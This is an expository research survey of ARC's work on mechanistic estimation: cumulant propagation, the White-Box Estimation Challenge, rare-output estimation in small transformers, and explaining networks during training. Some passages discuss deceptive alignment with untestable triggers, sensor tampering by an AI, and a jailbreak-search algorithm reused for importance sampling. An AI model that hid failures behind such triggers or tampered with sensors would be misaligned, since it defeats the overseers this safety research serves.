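There are about nᴷ cumulants of order K, and multiplying them by the weights takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. When K is at least 3, these cumulants can be stored in a factored form with about nᴷ⁻¹ numbers. This reduces the time by a factor of n without changing the answer, which makes the method faster than sampling.

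Suppose the target for the squared error, ε², lies between 1/nᴷ and 1/nᴷ⁻¹, so that order K is enough. Then nᴷ⁻¹ is at most 1/ε². Ignoring constants,

basic version: nᴷ⁺¹ = n² · nᴷ⁻¹ ≤ n²/ε²,
factored version: nᴷ = n · nᴷ⁻¹ ≤ n/ε².

Sampling needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total. The basic version therefore takes about as long as sampling, and the factored version is faster by a factor of n.

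*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves this in the limit of large n, averaged over the random weights. The theorem requires the number of hidden layers to stay fixed as n grows, the activation functions to be polynomials, and the target error to shrink no faster than some power of 1/n. The factor-of-n advantage also requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². The theorem does not cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, though the researchers believe they could extend the proof with more work. It also leaves constants that depend on depth unspecified, so it does not establish how wide a network must be before the method is more efficient than sampling.

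The researchers therefore measured performance on ReLU networks. They compared mean squared error with the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs), and used about 17 billion random inputs per network to establish the true averages. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factored algorithms did about 1,000 times better than sampling. With four hidden layers they did 10 to 100 times better, and with eight they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which chooses input points that are spread more evenly than random ones, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

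Errors build up with depth because each layer's approximation feeds into the next. The researchers conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most about a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. Doubling the depth multiplies this bound by 8 when K = 3 and by 16 when K = 4. With sampling, the average of N runs is equally accurate at any depth. Narrow networks are also difficult, and tracking more cumulants can make their estimates worse.

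The method also looks better when measured by operation count (FLOPs) than by running time. ARC acknowledges in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that its algorithms often do worse than sampling when compared by actual running time. Most of that time goes on minor operations that hardly affect the FLOP count, and nobody has seriously tried to speed them up. ARC expects better code to fix this.

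### Estimating rare outputs

The more important test for certification is estimating a probability too small to show up in samples. This test used networks of width 256, with the final ReLU replaced by a threshold function that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is therefore the probability that the input to this function exceeds 3. The K = 3 algorithm had about as many FLOPs as sampling needs for N = 5,695 runs.

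When the true probability is below 1/N (here about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴), sampling usually finds no examples, and always guessing zero has a smaller expected error. At probabilities 100 times lower, around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, cumulant propagation still had a relative error of less than 30 per cent. It outperformed every alternative the researchers tried down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N.

An error of 30 per cent would be small enough for most safety decisions. In these random networks, a rare output occurs when many small random contributions happen to add up, and low-order cumulants describe such sums well. But a network that behaves badly only after recognising a particular date does so because of a specific arrangement of weights, which low-order cumulants could miss entirely. Random networks are very unlikely to contain such an arrangement.

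### Products of random functions

The same approach works on other random problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* considers functions that multiply k simple factors, each with its own random parameters:

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) · F(c₂, x) · … · F(cₖ, x).

In the first problem, each factor is 1 if x lies on one side of a random plane through the origin and 0 otherwise. The average of the product is the probability that k random ReLU neurons are all active. In the second, x is a true-or-false assignment, and each factor is 1 if x satisfies a random clause such as "A or B or not C" and 0 otherwise. The average of the product is the fraction of assignments that satisfy every clause. The third problem is to estimate the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s.

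Multiplying out all the factors exactly would take exponentially long. ARC's algorithms instead multiply in one factor at a time and simplify the result after each step. They use the known distribution of the remaining factors to keep the parts of the running product that are likely to affect the final average most. ARC calls this kind of method a *deduction–projection estimator*, because it alternates between an exact deduction and a projection onto a simpler description. Cumulant propagation has the same form.

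Suppose there are two planes, and let z₁ and z₂ be standard Gaussians with correlation 0.1, where zᵢ is positive when x is on the correct side of plane i. If they were independent, both would be positive with probability 0.25. Approximating the indicator of zᵢ > 0 by the line 1/2 + zᵢ/√(2π) accounts for the correlation and gives 1/4 + 0.1/(2π) ≈ 0.2659, which matches the exact answer to four decimal places. The algorithm uses higher-degree polynomials for more planes and smaller errors.

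ARC reports that its methods roughly match or outperform sampling on the first two problems, ignoring logarithmic factors in the running time. They do worse on permanents. The methods work best when the factors have a lot of symmetry, which makes it easier to calculate which parts of the product matter.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, invited the public to improve on these algorithms. ARC acknowledged that its methods break down as depth grows, but was very confident that they could be significantly improved. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. ARC also encouraged entrants to use language models.

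In AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, each entry receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of every neuron in the last layer. The score, where lower is better, is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used. That share has a lower limit so that an inaccurate guess can't win by using very little compute. A separate prize goes to the idea that most advances ARC's work on mechanistic estimation.

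AIcrowd set the sizes and budgets as follows. The last column is simple arithmetic, counting two operations per weight.

| Round | Width | Layers | FLOPs per network | Runs the budget would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | about 65,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | about 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | about 65,000 |

No final results for either phase appear to be public as of 7 October 2026. Phase 2 accepts entries until 17 October. The public leaderboards are provisional because AIcrowd will decide the prizes by running each team's chosen entry on new networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best Phase 1 methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", and that the organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation compete.

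### Designed input points in Phase 1

Participants' accounts agree with the organisers. One team wrote in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that it had spent most of its effort on "the wrong branch", an analytic method. It had misread a table and believed the method was beating sampling. The team instead submitted a sampling-based estimator, which did 2.2 times better than the contest's Monte Carlo reference with equal compute. The entry described in *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* (2026) combined the two approaches by sampling through the first 31 layers and treating the last one analytically.

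Several strong entries ran the network on carefully chosen inputs. A ReLU network without bias terms doubles its output when its input doubles, so an estimator can handle the input's length exactly and average only over directions. The design, called a Kerdock set, consists of 129 groups of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, and any two directions from different groups have a cosine of exactly 1/16 or −1/16. Adding the opposite of each direction gives 66,048 inputs. For any polynomial of degree up to five, the average over these inputs equals the average over all directions.

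*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), an entry that used this kind of design, scored 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference. Part of the gain came from running the network with less compute. The method uses the same inputs for every network, so it uses the weights only to run the network.

The fullest comparison is *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published write-ups, made with the help of a language model. It reports that the best published cumulant-type method, from Team Puffi, reduced the error of ordinary K = 3 propagation by 77 per cent but was still 7.94 times worse than designed inputs on the same networks. The method also did worse than plain sampling, with a contest score of 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ against 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for the Monte Carlo reference.

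The census also reports an experiment by another participant, trim_qewas, who gave a Gaussian estimator the true mean and covariance at every layer. Even with this information, which a real entry would not have, the estimator would have placed only about fifth on the public leaderboard. Analytic methods were still useful near the start of the network. Team Puffi's best entry used designed inputs with an analytic estimate of the first nine layers, which reduced the error by 17.6 per cent.

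These figures are the participants' own and come from the public leaderboard. The organisers removed two entries with extremely low scores, and jamesrahenry notes that nobody has explained how those entries worked. AIcrowd's statement supports the general finding, which makes it more reliable than any particular ranking.

### The reversal in Phase 2

On the wider and shallower networks of Phase 2, cumulant methods are far ahead of sampling. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes a K = 3 entry with some fourth-order terms that ranked tenth on the public leaderboard on 10 September. The entry scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, about 200 times better than plain sampling. The sampling methods that won Phase 1 were not competitive at this size.

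The change fits ARC's conjecture about depth. The ratio of depth L to width n fell from 32/256 (1/8) to 16/1,024 (1/64). If the error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, this eightfold reduction lowers the error by a factor of 512 when K = 3, but does not improve sampling.

Deeper networks still require much more computation. Every ReLU layer adds some departure from a Gaussian, and the algorithm has to track each layer's contribution through all the later layers. When 504aldo left out a single layer's contribution, the final error rose about fourfold. The number of contributions grows with depth, and so does the number of layers each one passes through, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the depth. At the size used in Phase 2, ARC's published K = 3 algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget. 504aldo reduced the computation to about a quarter of the budget by rearranging the calculation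 and compressing the older contributions.

This entry relies partly on an empirical rule. It estimates most of the fourth-order terms as a multiple of the covariances, using one multiplier per layer, which 504aldo fitted on eight public networks. The rule halved the error, but 504aldo does not know why it works. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction. The leading entries are even more accurate and use even less compute, but their methods are not public.

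### What the contest means for the conjecture

Phase 1 does not refute the matching sampling principle, which is that a good mechanistic estimator exists. A contest lasting a few weeks can show only that nobody found one. The principle also allows the estimator to take a constant multiple of the time that sampling takes, so no result at a single size could strictly contradict it.

Phase 1 shows that the principle lacks support for deep networks, even when the weights are random and no explanation is needed. At width 256 and depth 32, no published mechanistic method matched plain sampling, though the principle requires at least that. ARC lists this as an open problem. It does not know how to match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width, or when width is fixed and the permitted error shrinks towards zero. Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, are likely to be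 harder still, because reusing even random weights can create structure.

The Phase 2 results are good evidence that cumulant propagation works on wide networks of moderate depth, and that it could be made to use much less compute. They are weaker evidence about the conjecture as a whole, because the organisers chose a network shape that would suit the method.

The success of designed inputs in Phase 1 also has limited value for safety, because a method could win the contest and still be useless for finding rare catastrophes. Both phases score estimates of an average, which evenly spread inputs measure very well. But if a network fails on one input in a billion, a fixed list of 66,048 inputs will almost certainly miss the failure, just as random sampling would.

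## Estimating and explaining small trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because different neurons are only weakly related. Training adjusts the weights so that neurons work together, and cumulant propagation's approximations can then fail badly. Researchers have studied this problem in small language models, networks of at most 1,408 parameters, and two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer.

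### Why training breaks the Gaussian approximation

Let x₁, …, xₙ be independent standard Gaussian inputs, and consider the function

f(x) = (x₁² + … + xₙ² − n)/√(2n).

A wide network with one hidden layer can approximate this function closely. The function f has mean 0 and variance 1 for every n, so an estimator that tracks only means and variances gives the same answer for every n. Treating f as Gaussian gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ that f exceeds 4. With n = 256, the true probability is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, roughly four times the Gaussian estimate. With n = 1, f exceeds 4 whenever x₁ is above 2.58 or below −2.58, which happens about 1 per cent of the time, so the Gaussian estimate is too low by a factor of about 300.

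The third cumulant of f, which would be 0 for a Gaussian, is 2.83/√n. It is small when many inputs each contribute a little and large when a single input determines the result. Random weights tend to spread a network's effects over many directions, but training can concentrate those effects in one direction if this lowers the loss. The largest cumulants may then be the high-order ones that cumulant propagation discards, so ARC does not expect the algorithm to work for arbitrary trained weights.

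### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. These models take a string of tokens (words or word fragments) and score every possible next token. Wu and Hilton took the highest-scoring token as the output and asked how often, on random inputs, it would be a particular token t, which stands in for a catastrophe.

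Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, Python code ending in a colon, English words, Spanish text, and the words "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters. In each distribution, tokens at different positions are independent. They developed their methods on four of the distributions and tested the finished versions on the other four as well.

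For most combinations of model and distribution, the test used 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. These probabilities were measured by running each model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion). Each estimator could use only about 2¹⁶ runs (65,536), so plain sampling would nearly always have returned zero.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution q that makes the target output more common. It then corrects for the change by weighting each success by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution:

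Pr[M(x) = t] = average over x from q of (p(x)/q(x)) · [1 if M(x) = t, otherwise 0].

For example, suppose the model outputs t only when two tokens both appear, and each has a probability of 1/1,000. The true probability of t is then 10⁻⁶. If q raises the probability of each token to 1/2, a quarter of the samples succeed. Each success has a weight of 10⁻⁶/(1/4) = 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is a quarter of this, or 10⁻⁶, which is correct.

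Wu and Hilton built q in two ways. *Independent token gradient importance sampling* (ITGIS) changes the token probabilities at each position separately, using the model's gradients to estimate how much each token would raise the score of t. It misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as when a model outputs t only if the last two tokens are the same. *Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling* (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give t a high score. Its steps come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding prompts that make language models break their safety rules.

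Either method returns zero if it never finds an input that produces t.

### Quadratic logit decomposition

*Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) can give a positive estimate without finding such an input. It runs the model on n random inputs and records the final activation each time, a list of 512 numbers from which the model computes its token scores. It rescales these activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, then splits each one into two parts:

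u = a + b.

The part of u along one chosen direction is a, and b is everything else. Wu and Hilton chose the direction of the shortest rescaled activation that would make the model output t. QLD treats a and b as independent, so it can combine the a from any of the n runs with the b from any other. The estimate is the share of these n² combinations that would produce t. With 65,536 runs, that is 4.3 billion combinations, but the algorithm sorts the values of a to avoid checking the combinations one by one.

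The gain depends on how evenly the output depends on a and b. Suppose both are standard Gaussian and the model outputs t with probability 10⁻⁹. If it outputs t when a + b is large enough, QLD needs about 32,000 runs. If the condition uses a + 2b instead, QLD needs about 100,000. If only a matters, QLD needs about a billion, the same as plain sampling.

QLD applies the presumption of independence to a trained network, but it is only partly mechanistic because it estimates the distribution of activations from samples. It then uses the weights to determine which activations would produce t.

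### How the methods scored

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate r against the true probability p with the formula p/r − ln(p/r) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. These are the averages over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
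| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents plain sampling. The Gaussian fit treats the gap between t's score and the highest score as Gaussian, and it is barely more accurate than the constant. QLD is more accurate than either, but on average it is less accurate than both importance-sampling methods at every model size.

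QLD did beat MHIS on Spanish text with four layers, with a lower score of 1.77 against 2.19. On hexadecimal strings, it scored 2.43, only slightly better than the 2.48 for a constant guess. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its score improved for a while and then levelled off, still worse than that of importance sampling, so the remaining error must come from the assumption that a and b are independent.

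### Why searching for bad inputs may fail

Importance sampling is closely related to red-teaming. Any method of finding bad inputs can become an importance sampler if its users can calculate the weights p(x)/q(x), so importance sampling fails whenever the search for bad inputs fails. Training the model to lower the estimate would mean training it on the bad inputs the search had found, which is ordinary adversarial training.

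Wu and Hilton's example is a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a given hash, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that hash as zero. Treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. If a catastrophe were any hash that begins with 60 zeros, the same argument would give 2⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸, whereas a search would need about 10¹⁸ attempts to find one.

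This case is theoretical, and the experiments include no trained model that behaves this way. Searching may remain the better method for ordinary failures. ARC is concerned about deceptive alignment, where the trigger may be something testers cannot produce. Developers could also train a model to lower an estimate like QLD's. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* includes a small demonstration of such training, in which ARC's researchers used cumulant estimates to train one network to imitate a random network of a different width.

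The failures in these experiments are also very different from the ones that matter. Developers could block a dangerous token, but a harmful plan may take thousands of tokens and several actions. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to define more realistic failures. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 ends its review of the code with "YES".

### Later work on rare outputs

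Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and distributions. Wu and Hilton had avoided an infinite loss on estimates of zero by fitting a correction to each method's outputs using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu objected that a developer would not know these probabilities in practice. They designed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets users choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

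Their own estimator, GA-AMLS, splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of typical activations and raises a threshold on how close they come to producing t. At each threshold it discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random without letting them drop below the threshold. If a tenth of the population passes each of nine thresholds, the estimate is (1/10)⁹ = 10⁻⁹.

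GA-AMLS needs a model of how activations are distributed to keep them plausible. Parulekar and Liu found that a few coordinates vary far more than the others, even in these small transformers. They used a distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian. In tuning, the Gaussian versions typically had about five times the loss.

When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS beat all earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because QLD usually overestimates. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so their lead in Wu and Hilton's scores may depend partly on the correction. An estimate of zero is the worst kind of error for a safety decision because it makes a real failure look impossible.

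Parulekar and Liu say that GA-AMLS is a diagnostic tool and does not certify anything. It models the rescaled activation coordinates as independent, and it may reach activations that no text could produce. The reference values for the true probabilities are also uncertain. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a typical error of 48 per cent.

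Rare failures can also come from the model's random choices. Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and estimate how often these choices lead to a harmful answer. They adjust the model's activations to make an unsafe version, collect harmful answers from it, and reweight them to match the original model. The method took 5 per cent of the samples that plain sampling needs. It covers complete answers instead of single tokens, but someone still has to supply the prompt.

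### AlgZoo and a network with ten parameters

QLD can produce an estimate without explaining how the model works. In January 2026 ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of recurrent networks and transformers small enough that someone might explain them completely. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each was trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC counts a description of a trained network as an explanation only if it yields a mechanistic estimate of the network's loss or accuracy.

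ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Such a network reads one number x at a time and updates its hidden neurons h, which start at 0:

h ← ReLU(A·h + B·x).

After the last number, it multiplies h by a third matrix to get a score for each position, and chooses the highest.

The smallest network in this family has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC built a version by hand that is always right. Call its neurons u and v. At each step it computes new values from the old ones:

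u ← ReLU(x − u + v), v ← ReLU(−x + u − v).

The final score is u − v for the first position and v − u for the second. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold (3, 0) after the first step and (2, 0) after the second. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly chooses the first position. In general, the final u − v equals the second number minus the first.

The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are slightly different. To explain its accuracy, ARC divided the plane of possible inputs (x₁, x₂) into six regions. Within each region, the second score minus the first has the form

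c₁x₁ − c₂x₂, with c₁ and c₂ both positive.

In four regions, knowing which of c₁ and c₂ is larger is enough to show that the network always answers correctly. In the other two, which contain the line x₁ = x₂, c₁ and c₂ agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network can go wrong only when x₁ and x₂ are almost equal.

The error rate follows from a little geometry. In each of these two regions, the wrong answers fill a thin wedge between the line x₁ = x₂ and the line c₁x₁ = c₂x₂. The angle of each wedge is about half of 1/2,048 of a radian, so the two together cover 1/2,048 of a radian. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians, so every direction in the plane is equally likely, and the error rate is

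1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000.

This is very close to the rate that ARC measured. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. By surprise accounting, the explanation comes to about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausible for the amount of optimisation that training applied.

### Where ARC's understanding stops

Checking every region works only for very short lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The next network ARC analysed has four hidden neurons, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries between regions to avoid checking them all, and its estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. The network has 32 parameters and is the largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands.

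The next one to receive serious attention has 432 parameters. It has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC found that two of its neurons, numbers 2 and 4, work almost independently of the rest. Written as r and s, they approximately follow the rule

r ← ReLU(r + s), s ← ReLU(x − r − s).

The sum r + s is always the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. If the inputs are 1, 3 and 2, the neurons hold (0, 1), then (1, 2), then (3, 0). Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded it. An estimator that treated these two neurons as unrelated would lose the relationship that makes them useful.

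Three more neurons use this pair. Neuron 7 holds the overall maximum minus the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar differences, but each leaves one earlier number out of the maximum. Leaving a number out helps with the task because the maximum falls only if that number is the largest, and it then equals the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these "leave-one-out" maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time.

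But ARC's hand-built network has 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network cannot be using the full design. Most of its other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in the hand-built network. The descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and nobody has worked out how those errors affect the final answer. ARC therefore has no good mechanistic estimate of the 95.3 per cent accuracy. It would consider an estimate as efficient as sampling to be a major research breakthrough, and has invited others to find one.

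### Readers' attempts at the 432-parameter network

Several readers attempted the challenge in the comments. One found that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a linear formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared, but acknowledged that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standard.

Martin Keane sorted the neurons into groups, including "comparators" that compare each new number with earlier ones and "wave neurons" that oscillate over time. When he set every input except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100 per cent, so its mistakes must involve the other eight numbers. He also found that disabling almost any neuron reduced accuracy sharply.

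Another commenter asked whether Keane could turn his account into a mechanistic estimate of accuracy by deriving the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then looked at which neurons are active at each step. For a known pattern of active neurons, the remaining steps combine into a single matrix. He used this to calculate the final state from the two largest numbers and their positions. To estimate accuracy, he would still need the probability of each pattern when all ten numbers are present.

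No solution that meets ARC's standard appears to be public as of 7 October 2026. A language model can easily do the tasks that the AlgZoo networks perform, so anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely should be able to explain these networks too.

### Two-layer networks with a trained second layer

In 2025 ARC also studied trained networks theoretically, using a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random, and training sets only the second layer's weights, which combine the hidden neurons into one number, z. A final activation function turns z into the output. The goal is an estimator that matches sampling for every choice of second-layer weights, on average over the random first layer.

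ARC begins by approximating z as a polynomial in the inputs and arranging its coefficients in arrays, one for each degree. It then calculates the cumulants of z by multiplying copies of these arrays together. The simplest case is a polynomial of degree two, such as f at the start of this section. Its coefficients form a matrix B, and when z has mean 0, a standard formula gives every higher cumulant:

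k-th cumulant = 2ᵏ⁻¹ · (k − 1)! · trace(Bᵏ),

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. With one input, B is the single number 1/√2, so the variance is 1 and the third cumulant is 2.83. In general, polynomials of higher degree require an infinite sum of such products.

The method therefore has to find the arrays and approximate the infinite sum. ARC includes the arrays in the explanation π, which has room for them as long as the number of samples to be matched is smaller than the width of the hidden layer. ARC also believes that an algorithm could learn the arrays during training. The sum is harder to approximate. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is time to calculate enough terms by brute force. ARC was still looking for an efficient method for layers that are large but not enormous.

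ARC described this as substantial progress but said the problem was not fully solved. It published no proof or measurements, and said the results were not ready for publication. It has since published its papers on random networks and random products, but no paper on trained two-layer networks seems to be public, so outsiders can't check the result. ARC also warned that a finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice because of its complexity, and that the setting is narrow. Real networks have many layers, and training changes all of them.

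### How to notice that an explanation is incomplete

An explanation can sound convincing and still leave out most of what a network does. ARC's account of neurons 2 and 4 is clear and probably correct, but it does not predict how often the network is right. A practitioner should therefore start by using the explanation to derive a numerical estimate and comparing that estimate with a measurement.

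A single close estimate of a network's accuracy proves little, because it can be close by chance or because whoever made it already knew the answer. ARC recommends adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy substantially, and comparing the estimated and measured accuracy of many noisy copies. If noise reduces one copy's accuracy from 95 to 70 per cent but the estimate stays at 95, the explanation must be missing something that the accuracy depends on.

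Training new networks from different random starting points is a better test but takes more compute. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 recurrent networks all learned to track perfectly whether a string contained an odd number of ones. But the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer, by the researchers' criterion, had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An explanation that fits one network may therefore be wrong for another with identical test results.

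The way an estimate fails can also show what is missing. If the error levels off as compute grows, as it did with QLD, an assumption is wrong and more samples will not help. If disabling a neuron lowers the network's accuracy but the explanation gives that neuron no role, the explanation is incomplete. It is a weaker sign if the estimate is less accurate than sampling with the same compute. ARC argues that this would mean the explanation has left out some structure, but the available estimators also do worse than sampling on deep random networks, which have no learned structure to explain.

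All of these tests require measurable behaviour. Wu and Hilton could check probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹ only because their models were small enough to run billions of times. If a failure is much rarer, or nobody can produce its trigger, there is no measured value to compare with the estimate.

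## Building the explanation while the agent is trained

Engineers already train small controllers together with proofs that the controllers behave safely. Nobody has a comparable method for neural networks in general. ARC conjectures that an algorithm could build an explanation of a network during training, using a similar amount of compute to the training itself, and has tried training one very small network on a mechanistic estimate.

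Explaining a network as it trains may be easier than explaining it afterwards. ARC could not explain a finished network with 432 parameters, but a single training step changes a network only slightly, so an explainer with a good account of the network before the step would only have to account for the change. Another reason to watch training is that cryptographic methods can in principle hide how a program works, even from someone who has the finished code.

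### Searching for the model and its explanation in parallel

Paul Christiano set out the argument in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* Training is a search for weights that give a low loss. Given a formal way to score explanations, finding one is also a search, and its difficulty depends on how much the searcher has to specify. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, already involves adjusting 175 billion parameters. Christiano hoped that an explanation of one simple behaviour, such as a correlation between the words "happy" and "smile", would need no more numbers than that.

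The crudest search tries random settings until one works. With this search, finding a network that takes 30 bits to specify requires about a billion attempts, and finding a 30-bit explanation takes no longer. Finding a 60-bit explanation would take about a billion times as long.

Local search changes a few bits of the weights at a time and keeps the improvements, so the argument has to hold at every step. If a ten-bit change to the weights requires at most a ten-bit change to the explanation, there are only about a thousand candidates for each change. Real training uses gradient descent, which is harder to analyse, but Christiano thought it very plausible that an argument for local search would extend to it.

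The stepwise argument assumes that the explanation was good before the step. If the explainer misses some structure, it starts the next step with an incomplete explanation, and repairing that explanation may take a much larger change than the one training just made to the agent.

### Explanations larger than the model

Christiano thought that an explanation can be larger than the model it explains. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. The rule takes perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a regularity in the grid's behaviour might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which the search that finds the rule would not find.

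He replied that the explainer can also use as much compute as it takes to run the model. Some regularities come from *gliders*, patterns of five live cells that travel across the grid. Gliders can cause a strong correlation only if they often arise by chance. With a margin of dead cells, a glider fills a 5 × 5 square. If each cell is live with probability one half, a given glider appears in about one in 34 million (2²⁵) such squares. A simulation in which gliders often arise must therefore process many more than 34 million cells, so a search with the same compute could find a glider by testing random squares.

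The resulting conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. In 2022 Christiano had neither a strong argument for it nor a clear counterexample, and thought it was the part of ARC's plan most likely to fail. He was still doubtful in 2026, when his estimate was less than 50 per cent.

If the conjecture is false, an AI might be able to predict the effects of both actions that protect people and actions that merely tamper with the sensors, but no efficient algorithm might be able to tell the two kinds of action apart. In that case, developers could not train an algorithm to distinguish them, even with perfect labels. Christiano suspected that an argument that such distinctions are learnable would probably show that explanations are learnable too.

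### The train-and-explain principle

The basic matching sampling principle only requires that a suitable explanation exist, while ARC's *train and explain* version also requires an algorithm that finds it. Let T be a training algorithm. It takes a random seed s, which determines the initial weights and the choice of training data, and returns the trained weights T(s). An explaining algorithm E takes the same seed and returns the explanation π = E(s). ARC conjectures that every architecture has an estimator G, and every T has an E, such that G is still mechanistic and matches sampling in time and accuracy. E must take at most a constant multiple of the time T takes. The squared error is now averaged over the seed s as well as the context c.

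Because E has the seed, it can follow every step of training. If E took as long as T, training would take twice as much computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. But the conjecture allows any constant-factor slowdown, so an explainer a thousand times slower than training would satisfy it and be useless.

A simple example shows why the record of training can help. Suppose T generates a million random networks, each with 10,000 possible inputs and outputs that behave like coin flips. A typical network's average output is within about 0.005 of 0.5. T keeps the network with the highest average, which will be about 0.524. T found this network by luck, so no structure in its weights explains the high average. But E has a record of the selection, so π can include the fact that this network was the best of a million, and G can raise its estimate accordingly. G cannot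 quickly check that this is true. ARC accepts this because the conjecture already requires G to be accurate on average over training runs.

Matching sampling is a weak requirement when failures are rare. Suppose the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ and the estimator is given the time a million runs would take. The principle allows a typical error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, thirty times the true rate, so an estimator that always returned zero would satisfy it. ARC expects estimators to do much better than this on trained networks, but the principle does not guarantee it.

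### What the advice could contain

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Estimating a random network is the base case. The inductive step is a rule that updates the advice after each gradient step, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

One proposal is that the advice describe a *structured distribution*, chosen so that the trained weights look like a random draw from it. For illustration, suppose training has added a shared component w to the input of every neuron in a layer, so that neuron i receives

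zᵢ = (w + rᵢ)/√2,

where w and the rᵢ are independent standard Gaussians. Any two neurons then have a correlation of 0.5, compared with about 1/16 in a random network of width 256. After ReLU their covariance is 0.145, but covariance propagation keeps only the leading term, 0.125, which is 14 per cent too low. The advice could identify w and describe the rest of the layer as random. The estimator would calculate the result for each value of w, treating the neurons as otherwise unrelated, and then average over w. In a layer with 65,536 weights, it takes only 256 numbers to specify how w depends on the layer's inputs.

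Mike Winer of ARC suggests that the advice an estimator needs may also be a whole series of programs that regenerate the weights. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a training set. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all of AlphaZero's weights, but running it means repeating all the training. A longer program might produce the weights faster, and an even longer one faster still.

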